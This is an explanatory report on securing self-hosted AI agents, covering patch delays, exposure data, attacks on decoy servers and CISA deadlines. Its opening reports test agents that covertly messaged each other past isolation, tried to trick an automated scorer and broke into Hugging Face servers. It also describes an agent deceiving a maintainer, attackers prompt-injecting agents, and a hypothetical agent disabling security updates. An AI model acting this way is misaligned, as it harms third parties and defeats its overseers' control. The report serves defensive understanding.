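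In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, and some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what the agents did in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

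OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a server that supplied their software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning suggests the main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

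Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says any unexplained removals were not important to its conclusions.

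According to OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, the agents used previously unknown flaws in the package server to get past the controls on internet access. They then found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its production machines. A prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release was behind most of this activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

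### What the tests imply for on-premises agents

Both organisations gave their agents hacking tasks and switched off safeguards that customers would normally have, so neither case was an ordinary on-premises deployment. AISI's counts don't show how often a company's ticketing agent would overreach, and AISI itself won't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The cases do show that some current models can act far outside their task without anyone telling them to, and that isolation can fail to contain them.

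An earlier event in OpenAI's report, from a training run in May 2026, is closer to office work. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get access by attacking the package server, but failed. This happened in training, but workplace agents often encounter broken links and files they can't open. A company could reduce the risk by making it easy for an agent to stop and report that it can't finish.

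A company that uses a provider's model usually gets the provider's filters with it, but a company that downloads a model and runs it on site has to install and maintain any filters itself. However, the models in these tests may be more capable than those a company can run on its own hardware, which would make the same behaviour less likely to succeed on site.

### Are agents a new kind of insider?

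Some security specialists argue that agents are a new insider threat. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason traditional controls aren't enough for software that can hold legitimate credentials and improvise. In Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, Ryan McCurdy of the database software company Liquibase says an agent can be both the target of an attack and the actor inside the company. A compromised agent might stay within its permissions, so he would apply the same checks to every change an agent makes, whether or not anyone suspects the agent.

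Others reply that the underlying problem is badly managed permissions. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. *Agentic AI’s Next Breach Will Start in the API Path*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, describes how this happens. A company grants an agent broad permissions to make a pilot project run smoothly, the pilot becomes part of daily work, and nobody reviews the permissions. Companies have made the same mistake with ordinary service accounts for years.

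Several of these commentators work for companies that sell security products or advice, but academics and policy researchers disagree as well. In IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk*, Ram Bala of Santa Clara University says AI agents are very different computing systems and security teams need to think about them differently. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects the idea of "rogue" models. She thinks a badly worded task or missing safeguards can still lead to an unpredictable action.

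The patching agent mostly supports the view that agents inherit old problems, since its permissions were too broad and narrower ones would have protected the logs. But a conventional patching script with the same permissions would have been safer, because it would only install patches and would not take other instructions. When an agent replaces the script, anyone who can send it a message can use permissions that used to be harmless. The coding-assistant malware also fits the inheritance view, since hiding in configuration files is an old technique.

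The evidence from the Hugging Face break-in is more mixed. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package server, and in June agents exploited a flaw to turn that credential into administrator access. Hugging Face users had also left credentials exposed online. Because these failures are familiar, Blank calls the break-in as much an identity and access incident as a technical one.

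OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests agents could make. Two days later, agents found another way to exchange messages. According to METR, this needed only the minimal permissions required to install packages. Narrower permissions would have limited some of the damage, but the agents could still communicate with the least access their work required. The agents also found new software flaws, which a review of permissions would not have revealed.

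The AISI tests are the best evidence that agents pose a new kind of risk. The agent needed only open internet access, not a stolen credential, to create fake identities and pressure a maintainer. Tighter network controls, which AISI is now adding, would have stopped it. But an organisation that lets a conventional program download tools from the internet doesn't have to consider whether the program will use the connection to deceive people.

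Inherited permissions therefore explain most of the risk from user misuse and much of the damage a takeover can do, but they explain overreach less well. Calling an agent an "insider" describes its access accurately but can mislead a company about how to respond. Employers deter human insiders with the threat of dismissal or prosecution and watch for grudges and money problems, but these methods don't work on an agent. But a company can limit an agent's access to the minimum each task needs and remove that access when the task ends, which would be impractical with most employees.

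## How long do self-hosted agents stay unpatched, and how soon are they attacked?

Attackers sometimes look for a newly published flaw in agent software within hours, while many users take weeks or months to install the fix. In May 2026, a scanner started probing for a flaw in one agent framework less than four hours after the flaw was published. In January, a scan for servers running n8n, a popular automation tool, found that almost half were still vulnerable about seven weeks after the fix came out. Most of these measurements cover machines that anyone on the internet can reach, so they apply only partly to an agent inside a company's own network.

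### Three dates

The patching gap does not show whether anyone was attacking a flaw before the organisation installed the fix. Working that out takes three dates: when the fix became available, when the first known attack happened, and when the organisation installed the fix. The exposure to known attack is then:

exposure = the larger of zero and (date installed − date of first known attack)

Suppose a company installs every fix 30 days after its release. If the first known attack comes on day 40, exposure is zero. If it comes on day 10, exposure is 20 days. If attacks started five days before the fix was released, exposure is 35 days, which is longer than the 30-day patching delay.

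The result is a minimum because it counts from the first attack that somebody noticed. Security companies detect many attacks with honeypots, decoy servers that look like ordinary installations and record what visitors do. A honeypot can't record attacks on other machines, so the real first attack may have come earlier.

How soon a server is attacked also depends on whether "attack" means probing or a successful compromise. Someone probes a server by sending a request to find out whether it is vulnerable, and compromises it by reading its data or running their own commands on it. Probing is very common. The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoy AI servers between October 2025 and January 2026, and its analysts judged that most were reconnaissance, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026).

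### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents with little programming. The security company Tenable found a flaw in it, CVE-2026-5027, that lets an attacker write files anywhere on the server and so take control of it. Tenable tried three times to contact the developers in January and February 2026, then published the details on 27 March, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fix came out on 15 April, 19 days after the details became public.

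A company that patches after 30 days would have installed the fix on 15 May. VulnCheck, which tracks attacks on known vulnerabilities, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June, more than three weeks later. The patching company's exposure therefore appears to be zero.

The margin was much smaller. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity describe a VulnCheck decoy that an attacker took over through this flaw on 20 May, five days after the company would have patched. VulnCheck only set up the decoy on 12 May, so it couldn't have recorded any attacks before then.

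The Hacker News reported that the early attacks mostly wrote test files, which is close to probing. The attacker on this decoy went further, installing remote-control software, setting a program to run every hour and collecting the server's credentials over about ten days. A company that installed the fix on 1 June would have been exposed for 12 days. If this attacker had broken in during that time, the update would have closed the hole but left the remote-control software in place, and the attacker would still have had the credentials.

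The date of the first known attack also depends on whose list a company follows. By mid-August, VulnCheck had listed 12 Langflow vulnerabilities as exploited, 11 of them added in 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had included only six of the 12 in its similar list, which many organisations use to decide what to patch first. CISA added one of them on the same day as VulnCheck and another, CVE-2026-0770, more than five months later. A company that waited for CISA to list that flaw could have thought it had never been exposed, even though attacks had been going on for months.

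Attackers also exploit old flaws. In April 2026 an attacker broke into another VulnCheck decoy through a Langflow flaw that VulnCheck had listed as exploited a year earlier. The attacker started mining cryptocurrency on it in late May and switched off its audit logging in June. SecurityWeek reports attacks on another Langflow flaw, made public in January 2026, that affects only versions up to 1.4.2. VulnCheck's decoys in the UK had recorded more than 360 attempts to exploit it. Users who had kept Langflow reasonably up to date, even if often a month late, were safe from that flaw.

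### PraisonAI

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together, came with an older server program whose login check was switched off. Anyone who could reach the server could list its agents and start their work. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, measured how soon someone tried this, using decoys that the security company Sysdig runs at several cloud providers. The first request aimed at the flaw arrived 3 hours and 44 minutes after the security advisory appeared at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026.

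If the fix came out with the advisory, a company that patches after 30 days would have installed it on 10 June, after almost 30 days of exposure. The fix may have come out later, which would have lengthened the exposure. Version 4.6.34 contains the fix, but Clark notes that the newest version on Python's public package index was still 4.6.33 at the time of publication.

The period of almost 30 days starts from a probe. An automated scanner sent about 70 requests in 50 seconds, then did the same eight minutes later. It confirmed the flaw by obtaining the list of agents without logging in, but didn't start any of their work. Clark thinks it was recording vulnerable servers for someone to attack later. He doesn't report a successful compromise, so the period of exposure to a damaging attack could have been much shorter.

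The possible damage depended on what the owner had set up the agents to do. An attacker could run up the owner's bill with a model provider, or trigger agents that write files or send messages. The owner might not find out even afterwards, because these requests look the same as legitimate ones in the application's logs.

PraisonAI had about 7,100 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, compared with Langflow's 153,000. Attackers evidently look for flaws in less popular agent software too. Clark says Sysdig has seen similarly fast attacks on flaws in three other AI tools, including a different flaw in Langflow. But Sysdig chooses which cases to publish, and fast attacks make better stories, so these cases don't show how long attackers typically take.

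### n8n, OpenClaw and Ollama

For three other widely used products, the main evidence is a count of servers on the internet. Such counts can measure quite different things.

n8n connects business applications and AI models into automated workflows. Its developers fixed CVE-2026-21858, which has the maximum severity score of 10, on 18 November 2025. The advisory followed on 7 January 2026, according to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026). Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, then found 26,512 hosts. Its published search covers only versions older than the fix, so these servers were unpatched as well as visible.

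Cybersecurity Dive reports a much larger count from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that also scans the internet. Shadowserver found more than 105,000 vulnerable installations out of over 230,000, or about 46%, but its estimate later fell to about 59,500. Some owners had probably installed the fix, but others may have taken their servers offline, and Shadowserver may have refined its method. Even the lower figure is more than twice the Censys count, so neither is precise.

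Rapid7 explains that an attacker could use the flaw only if the server's owner had built a certain kind of web form for uploading files, so not all of these servers were open to attack. Neither Censys nor Cybersecurity Dive knew of any confirmed large-scale attacks in January. Bangladesh's national incident response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, later saw attack attempts on some of 35 apparently unpatched addresses in the country (*Critical Vulnerability in n8n (CVE-2026-21858) affects Hosts in Bangladesh*).

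OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own machines to run commands, handle messages and use other services for them. Its developers fixed several serious flaws in a version released on 29 January 2026. HEAL Security, citing data from the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, reports that 78% of the installations visible on the internet still ran older versions. Researchers recognised these by the product's former names, Clawdbot and Moltbot.

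The 78% is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered SecurityScorecard's research on 9 February, 11 days after the fix. If the figure dates from about then, it would include companies that install patches 30 days after their release, since they wouldn't have installed this one until 28 February.

SecurityScorecard's other figures changed quickly. SiliconANGLE gives 28,663 addresses, with 12,812 installations (about 45%) open to takeover. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives more than 40,000 installations, 35.4% of them vulnerable. The total usually falls after the first scan for a flaw as owners install the fix, but OpenClaw's rose because so many new people installed it. The vulnerable percentage could therefore have fallen because new users downloaded the fixed version while existing users did nothing.

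Many companies use the inference server Ollama to run models on their own machines. Researchers at the data security company Cyera found a flaw in it that lets an attacker read the program's memory, including other people's prompts. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama's developers shared a proposed fix on 25 February 2026, but the vulnerability had no published CVE identifier until 1 May. SecurityWeek reports that version 0.17.1 contains the fix.

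In early May, Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers on the public internet. It didn't say how many had installed the fix, so the figure is an upper limit on how many visible servers were vulnerable.

The table shows what each count covers. None of them measures how many servers attackers had compromised.

| Software | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| n8n (Shadowserver) | More than 105,000, later about 59,500 | Visible and vulnerable |
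| n8n (Censys) | 26,512 | Visible and running a vulnerable version |
| OpenClaw | More than 40,000 | Visible; 35.4% flagged as vulnerable |
| Ollama | About 300,000 | Visible; versions not reported |
| Langflow (Censys) | About 7,000 | Visible; versions not reported |
| Langflow (VulnCheck) | "Hundreds" | Visible, active and vulnerable |

Hexnode notes that the 7,000 figure for Langflow includes historical records, so some of those servers may no longer exist. Judging by the other Langflow figure, someone who read 7,000 as the number of vulnerable servers could overstate the problem at least sevenfold.

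### Missing logins

An up-to-date server is still easy to attack if it doesn't require a login. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a 2026 survey of this problem by the security company Intruder, which searched public records of website certificates for names that suggest AI, such as those starting with "ai" or "llm". The search found just over 2 million hosts with about 1 million exposed services, which Marr calls "merely a slice" of the total.

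Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% replied without asking for a login. Access without a login was much rarer in some other products. Intruder found 92 open installations among more than 2,650 of Flowise, which is used to build agents, 25 among more than 300 of Langflow, and 24 among more than 12,000 of Open WebUI, a chat interface. Marr says many of these projects don't switch on authentication by default, so the differences may partly reflect each product's default settings.

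These figures measure missing logins, but Intruder also did a small check on patching. In a sample of installations of one AI tool, over 90% had serious known vulnerabilities. A week later, after researchers had found another serious flaw overnight, none of the installations had the fix. Marr doesn't name the tool or give the sample size. The second result is weak evidence of neglect, since even a careful administrator may need more than a night to install a fix.

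### What attackers do once they get in

Wiz, a cloud security company, ran decoys of several AI products for 90 days. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes real compromises as well as probing. Several attacks were on LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from a company's software to outside model providers and holds the company's key for each provider. Some attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software through a flaw in the function that tests LiteLLM's connections to tools. Others read LiteLLM's master key from the memory of the running program, which suggests that they, or whoever wrote their software, knew LiteLLM well.

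The decoys also recorded apparent prompt injection. On several agent products, attackers appear to have told the agent to run a command that would contact a server they controlled. A connection to the server showed them that the agent had obeyed, and they could then send it further commands. In some of these attacks, they went on to install mining software. Wiz didn't capture the text of the instructions and inferred their probable content from the commands that ran. If Wiz is right, attackers are already using prompt injection against ordinary self-hosted agents.

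Wiz doesn't report how many attacks it recorded or how long each decoy survived, so its data show what attackers do but not how likely an attack is. VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful attempts on its Langflow decoys, using three flaws. But one attacker can break into the same decoy many times, and VulnCheck left the decoys vulnerable on purpose.

### Does AI make attacks faster?

When developers release a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take considerable time and expertise. Clark, citing a project called the Zero Day Clock, says attackers can now use AI to produce a working attack within minutes.

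His own measurements don't test that claim. The PraisonAI advisory described the flaw, and sending a request without a login is simple, so a person could easily have added the check to an existing scanner in under four hours. Wiz offers more relevant evidence, reporting that attackers targeting open-source AI software often start exploiting a flaw as soon as the fix appears in the code, before the flaw has a CVE identifier. But Wiz doesn't give dates or say how much of the work AI did.

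The claim is still plausible because OpenAI's test agents found previously unknown flaws during the Hugging Face break-in, and working out a flaw from its fix is usually easier than finding a new one. If attackers routinely work out flaws from fixes, releasing a fix could itself start the attacks. Companies would then be exposed for nearly as long as they take to patch, so one that patches after 30 days would be exposed for most of a month each time, as with PraisonAI.

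### Agents behind a firewall

Internet scans miss agents reachable only from a company's internal network, and these may be far more common than visible ones. Wiz found servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, in at least 80% of the cloud environments it examined. Only 5% had one exposed to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so a scan would have found at most about one in 16 of the environments with these servers. The proportion could be different on company premises.

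Many of the visible servers are probably rented machines or hobby projects, whose owners may patch faster or slower than a company with its own data centre. A professional IT department has staff to install updates, but they may put off updating an internal agent because they think outsiders can't reach it. The n8n figures still make it likely that many on-premises agents stay unpatched for weeks after a fix is available, but they can't show what share do.

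The speed of attacks on decoys applies less well to internal agents. Most decoys are on the open internet, where a scanner can try every address in turn, while a firewall stops scanners from reaching an internal agent directly. This protection depends on the firewall working as the company expects. Marr describes agent platforms that anyone could open from the internet, although their users clearly believed they were internal.

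Some flaws also let attackers get around the firewall. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, one of the January flaws affected even copies of OpenClaw that accepted connections only from their own machine. Scans would miss these copies, but an attacker could take control of the agent through the user's browser if the user opened a malicious web page.

Employees are already inside the firewall, and default settings often make an attack easier for them. Ollama starts without a login and accepts connections from any network the machine is on. OpenClaw also accepted such connections by default, according to Techzine. If a company's ticketing agent uses an unpatched Ollama server with these settings, a user insider in the accounts department could use the memory flaw to read colleagues' questions and any records the agent had retrieved for them. Until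 someone installs the fix or restricts access to the server, she can read much of what an administrator can. Cyera lists shared internal assistants like this one among the systems most at risk.

Decoys on the internet don't show when an employee first tries an attack, so a cautious company could count exposure from the day the details of a vulnerability became public. The table compares both methods for a company that patches after 30 days. All dates are in 2026 unless marked.

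| Software | Details public | Fix available | Fix installed | Exposure from first known attack | Exposure from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 27 March | 15 April | 15 May | None | 49 days |
| PraisonAI | 11 May | 11 May at the earliest | 10 June or later | Almost 30 days or more, counted from probing | 30 days or more |
| n8n | 7 January | 18 November 2025 | 18 December 2025 | None | None |
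| OpenClaw | 3 February | 29 January | 28 February | Unknown, as the reports give no date for a first attack | 25 days |
| Ollama | 1 May | 25 February, if released at once | 27 March | None reported by early May | None |

Langflow's exposure changes the most, from none to seven weeks. The zeros for n8n and Ollama are right only if nobody worked out the flaw from the fix before the details were published. Both projects publish their code, so a skilled employee or a capable AI model could have done this while the company was still waiting to update.

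## Why do security fixes arrive late, and what shortens the delay?

Security fixes reach on-premises agents late because the organisation has to learn of each fix, find the affected machines, test the new version and restart the service, and any of these steps can take weeks. Preparing in advance can shorten the delay for most software flaws. A new version of the model takes longer to test, and no update removes prompt injection.

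Late patching is common throughout IT. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon data showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days. These figures cover all kinds of software, and agents add some delays of their own.

### From release to installation

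Suppose the company with the ticketing agent runs its model on Ollama, the inference server whose memory flaw could reveal other people's prompts. If the company relied on CVE alerts, it would not have heard about the flaw until 65 days after the developers shared a proposed fix. Installing each new version when it came out would probably have protected the company much sooner.

Once the company knows about the flaw, it has to find every copy of Ollama. The one behind the ticketing agent is easy to find, but developers may have installed others on their own computers, and another supplier's product may contain Ollama under a different name.

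Someone then has to rank the fix against dozens of others by urgency. CISA rates flaws on whether attackers can automate an attack and how much control they would gain. According to CISA, every CVE has these ratings, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* puts the coverage at only 45.8%. His company, VulnCheck, sells its own ratings, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. If a flaw has no rating, an employee has to read the advisory and judge the urgency. Even a good rating can't account for the agent's permissions. A flaw in the runtime is far more urgent if the runtime holds a credential for the payroll system than if it can only search help pages.

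Testing the new version properly requires a second machine with similar graphics chips. These chips are expensive, so a small company may have only one such machine and have to test on the live agent or skip the test.

Approval can stall because several teams run different parts of the system. The IT department may run the operating system, while machine-learning engineers run the inference server and the support desk runs the agent. Each may expect another team to approve a fix. In TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, Theresa Lanowitz of the analyst firm Omdia stresses that teams need to know who is responsible for each task. Erik Nost of Forrester, another analyst firm, says typically only large organisations have the resources to fix urgent flaws within three days.

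An approved fix then usually waits for a maintenance window, a period when staff expect the service to be down. The fix takes effect only after a restart, because the old version keeps running in memory even once the new one has been copied onto the server. A restart can interrupt the agent mid-task. If the agent has opened a ticket but hasn't yet recorded doing so, it may open the same ticket again after the restart.

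Finally, the company must check that the new version is running everywhere and that no attacker got in before it was installed. A patch generally doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, as CISA notes in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. For an agent, this check should cover its instructions and scheduled jobs, and the company should replace any credentials an attacker could have read.

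The restart can destroy evidence that this check needs, because a machine loses the data in its memory when it turns off. For the most urgent cases, CISA advises agencies to copy this data before patching, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. If an inference server keeps few logs, its memory may hold the only trace of an attacker's requests.

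### The layers that need fixes

The company has to repeat this process for every layer of the agent, and different suppliers announce fixes in different ways.

| Layer | Who issues the fix | How the operator learns of it | What may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and graphics-chip drivers | Chip maker or server maker | Each maker's security bulletins | The inference server may not work with the new driver; the whole machine usually has to restart |
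| Containers, which package a program with the files it needs | Whoever built the container, or the publisher of the software inside it | A scanner that compares the contents with lists of known flaws | The program may not work with newer versions of those files |
| Inference server | Open-source project or software company | Release notes and CVE alerts | The model may not load, or its replies may change format |
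| Agent runtime | Open-source project or software company | Release notes and CVE alerts, or sometimes only the list of code changes | Saved memory, instructions or approval settings may stop working |
| Tool connectors | The connector's maker, or the company's own developers | The maker's notices; nobody announces flaws in connectors built in-house | Searches or actions may fail |
| Model weights | The model's developer, or the company if it fine-tuned the model | Announcements of new versions, which may not mention security | Any behaviour, including refusals and the choice of tools |

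A fix in one layer can force changes in another. For example, a new version of the inference server may need a newer driver, so a small fix can require a restart of the whole machine. Similarly, if a developer releases an improved model, a company that fine-tuned the old one has to repeat the fine-tuning to benefit.

The NSA and its partners recommend tracking hardware makers' security notices, preferably in the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard format that lets software match each notice against the company's equipment automatically. Automatic matching helps little with small projects that announce fixes only on a web page.

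### Delays particular to agents

Many agent projects are young and release new versions often, sometimes without saying that a version fixes a security flaw. The developers of n8n fixed its most serious flaw 50 days before they published the advisory. Holding back the details gives users time to update before attackers learn of the flaw, but it only helps users who update without being told about the flaw.

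Frequent releases also make testing harder. If a project releases a version every week and a company spends two weeks testing each one, the version it installs is already two releases behind. A release may also combine a security fix with new features, so the company has to accept both or neither. And when an advisory comes out, the public package index may not have the fixed version yet, as happened with PraisonAI.

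The IT department also can't patch an agent it doesn't know about. An employee might install one to save time on a project, then leave it running after the project ends. Inventories can miss even known software if its name changes, as OpenClaw's did twice. The NSA and its partners tell teams outside IT to work with the IT department when deploying an AI system and to confirm that the environment meets the department's standards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that some agents and tools load new software packages while they run. An inventory could therefore become outdated within hours.

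Model updates take longer because they can change the agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. A new model might write better replies but choose the wrong tool more often, or follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored. In April 2024, before most of today's agents existed, the NSA and its partners advised organisations to fully evaluate a new version's accuracy, performance and security before deploying it. This evaluation matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's mistake can change company records.

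The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that no single patch removes prompt injection and that input controls such as filters can only partly reduce the risk. A company that judges its agent's safety by counting unpatched CVEs would miss this weakness.

### An agent that disables updates

An agent can also delay fixes itself. The same agencies give a hypothetical example in which an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. This would be specification gaming, like the gym booking.

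The agencies recommend testing agents against security requirements as well as performance goals. The company in this example could also exclude planned maintenance from its uptime measure and deny the agent permission to change update settings. The new uptime measure would help with people too, because an IT team judged on uptime has a similar reason to postpone restarts.

### Preparing for faster fixes

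The most useful preparation is a complete inventory of components. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product. With these lists, the company could search for "Ollama" and find copies inside other products. The company would also need to record its drivers, connectors and model versions, and update the inventory after every change. Much of the work is in these updates, especially for projects that release weekly.

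The agencies suggest finding unofficial agents by comparing those running with a register of approved agents, and denying unregistered agents access to company systems. This would give employees a reason to register their agents. However, employees might get around the rule by giving an agent their own password, and the connected systems might not be able to distinguish the agent from the employee.

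If a company puts software fixes and model changes on separate tracks, the slower model testing doesn't delay the fixes. A fix to the login check in an agent runtime might need an hour of testing, while a new model might need weeks. The company has to confirm that each runtime release belongs on the software track, because a new version may also change the standing instructions or the default model. If the newest version works only with a model the company hasn't finished evaluating, it may also need to maintain an older version for longer.

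Both tracks benefit from a fixed set of tests. The ticketing agent's tests could include 200 old requests with known correct outcomes, some of them containing hidden instructions. Running the same requests on the old and new versions shows whether anything has become worse. But passing all 200 does not prove that the new version is safe. If the requests are independent and typical of real use, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with no failures is given by:

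(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%

The 0.05 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a month, the test could therefore have missed a failure rate of up to about 15 a month. Agents can respond differently to identical prompts, so the company should repeat the most dangerous requests several times. It should also add new requests occasionally, since attackers won't limit themselves to the tricks in the test set.

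In a staged rollout, the company updates a few machines or users before the rest. With four servers, it could update one, watch it for two days and then update the other three, which stay vulnerable in the meantime. It might shorten the wait if attackers are already using the flaw. A company with one server can't stage a software fix this way, but it may be able to try a new model with a small group of employees.

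The NSA and its partners also recommend being able to return quickly to the last version known to work. This makes it safer to install a fix after a short test, because the company can undo the change if something breaks. Rolling back also restores the flaw, so the company needs another way to block attacks until it can reinstall the fix. If the new version has converted the agent's memory to a new format, the old version may not be able to read it, so the company also needs a copy of the agent's persistent state from before the update.

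### Official deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive for federal civilian agencies, sets the main US deadlines for fixing security flaws. Each deadline depends on whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total or partial control. The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix most listed flaws, regardless of the other three factors.

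An on-premises agent inside an agency's own network is usually not publicly exposed, meaning that nobody outside can reach it directly. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, gives these deadlines for such systems:

| On CISA's list? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
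| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total or partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total or partial | 60 days |
| No | No | Total or partial | Next major upgrade |

Tenable disagrees with Netzer on one point, giving three days for any listed flaw that allows total control, even if attackers can't automate the attack and the system isn't exposed. Netzer's 14 days is more likely to be right because it fits the simpler rule in Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Under that rule, the three-day deadline applies to flaws that meet at least three of the four criteria, and this case meets only two.

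The question about public exposure does not account for insiders. Suppose CISA rated the Ollama flaw as automatable with partial control and did not list it as exploited. An agency would have 14 days to fix a public server but 60 days to fix an internal one, even though employees on the network might be able to exploit the flaw. An agency with many people on its internal network could reasonably set a shorter deadline for internal servers.

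Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. The directive excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems, and it applies to contractors only if their contracts require it. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, sets matching rules for cloud providers. These take effect on the same date, and providers that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. A private company that runs its own agent has no deadline under either set of rules unless a contract imposes one, though CISA encourages other organisations to adopt similar practices.

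It is unclear whether agencies can patch this quickly. CISA analysed one agency's vulnerabilities and found that only 1% would need a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told Federal News Network that agencies should be able to meet the three-day limit. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can do so today.

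The EU's Cyber Resilience Act mainly binds manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, and doesn't set a deadline for the organisations that use these products to install fixes. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, from 11 September 2026 manufacturers must give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also fix flaws without delay during a product's support period and, where technically feasible, release security fixes separately from new features. That would make it easier for users to handle security fixes and feature updates separately, but the manufacturers' duties don't cover open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

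### A monthly timetable for an air-gapped site

Someone has to carry every update into an air-gapped site, along with any other software the update needs, because the site can't download missing parts. The supplier signs the update with a secret key, and the site uses a matching public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. A valid signature doesn't prove that the update is safe, since an attacker inside the supplier's systems might be able to get malicious software signed. An old version with known flaws would also have a valid signature, so the site has to check the version number too.

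Suppose staff outside the site finish collecting updates on the 25th of each month and carry them in on the 1st. Administrators test them until the 8th and install them on the 10th. A fix released on 26 January 2027 would miss the 1 February delivery by one day. The table compares when that fix would be installed under the normal schedule and with an emergency delivery.

| Step | Monthly delivery | Emergency delivery |
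|---|---|---|
| Supplier releases the fix | 26 January | 26 January |
| Outside staff download it and check the signature | By 25 February | 26 January |
| Staff carry it in and check it again | 1 March | 27 January |
| Administrators test it on a spare machine | 2–8 March | 27–28 January |
| Administrators install it, restart the agent and verify the result | 10 March | 29 January |
| Patching gap | 43 days | 3 days |

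If the supplier had released the fix a day earlier, the site would have installed it on 10 February, after 16 days. Fortnightly deliveries would cut the longest gap to about 30 days but double the number of deliveries and test periods.

If the site belonged to a federal civilian agency, the monthly schedule would meet the 60-day deadline but miss the 14-day one even in the best case. The agency would need emergency deliveries for flaws on CISA's list. These require staff on call and leave only a day or two for testing, and each one is another chance to bring in malware. New models can stay on the monthly schedule, or a slower one. The NSA and its partners recommend inspecting a newly acquired model in a secure, separate area before running it in the normal environment, using tools that look for malicious code if suitable ones are available.

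### When a fix has to wait

A company that can't install a fix yet can sometimes block attackers from reaching the flaw. Under FedRAMP's rules, cloud providers may not need a full fix if they can keep attackers from reaching a flaw over the internet or automating an attack on it. The CISA directive also gives agencies more time to patch a public system if they take it off the internet. An agent on an internal network gets no extra time this way because it was never publicly exposed.

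For the Ollama flaw, the company could let only the ticketing agent's runtime connect to the inference server. The employee in accounts could still ask the agent questions but could no longer send requests directly to the server. If the flaw were in the connector to the ticketing system, the company could switch off that tool, and the agent could still answer questions. Either change takes much less time than testing a new version, but the company has to know in advance which other programs use the same connection, or it may break them.

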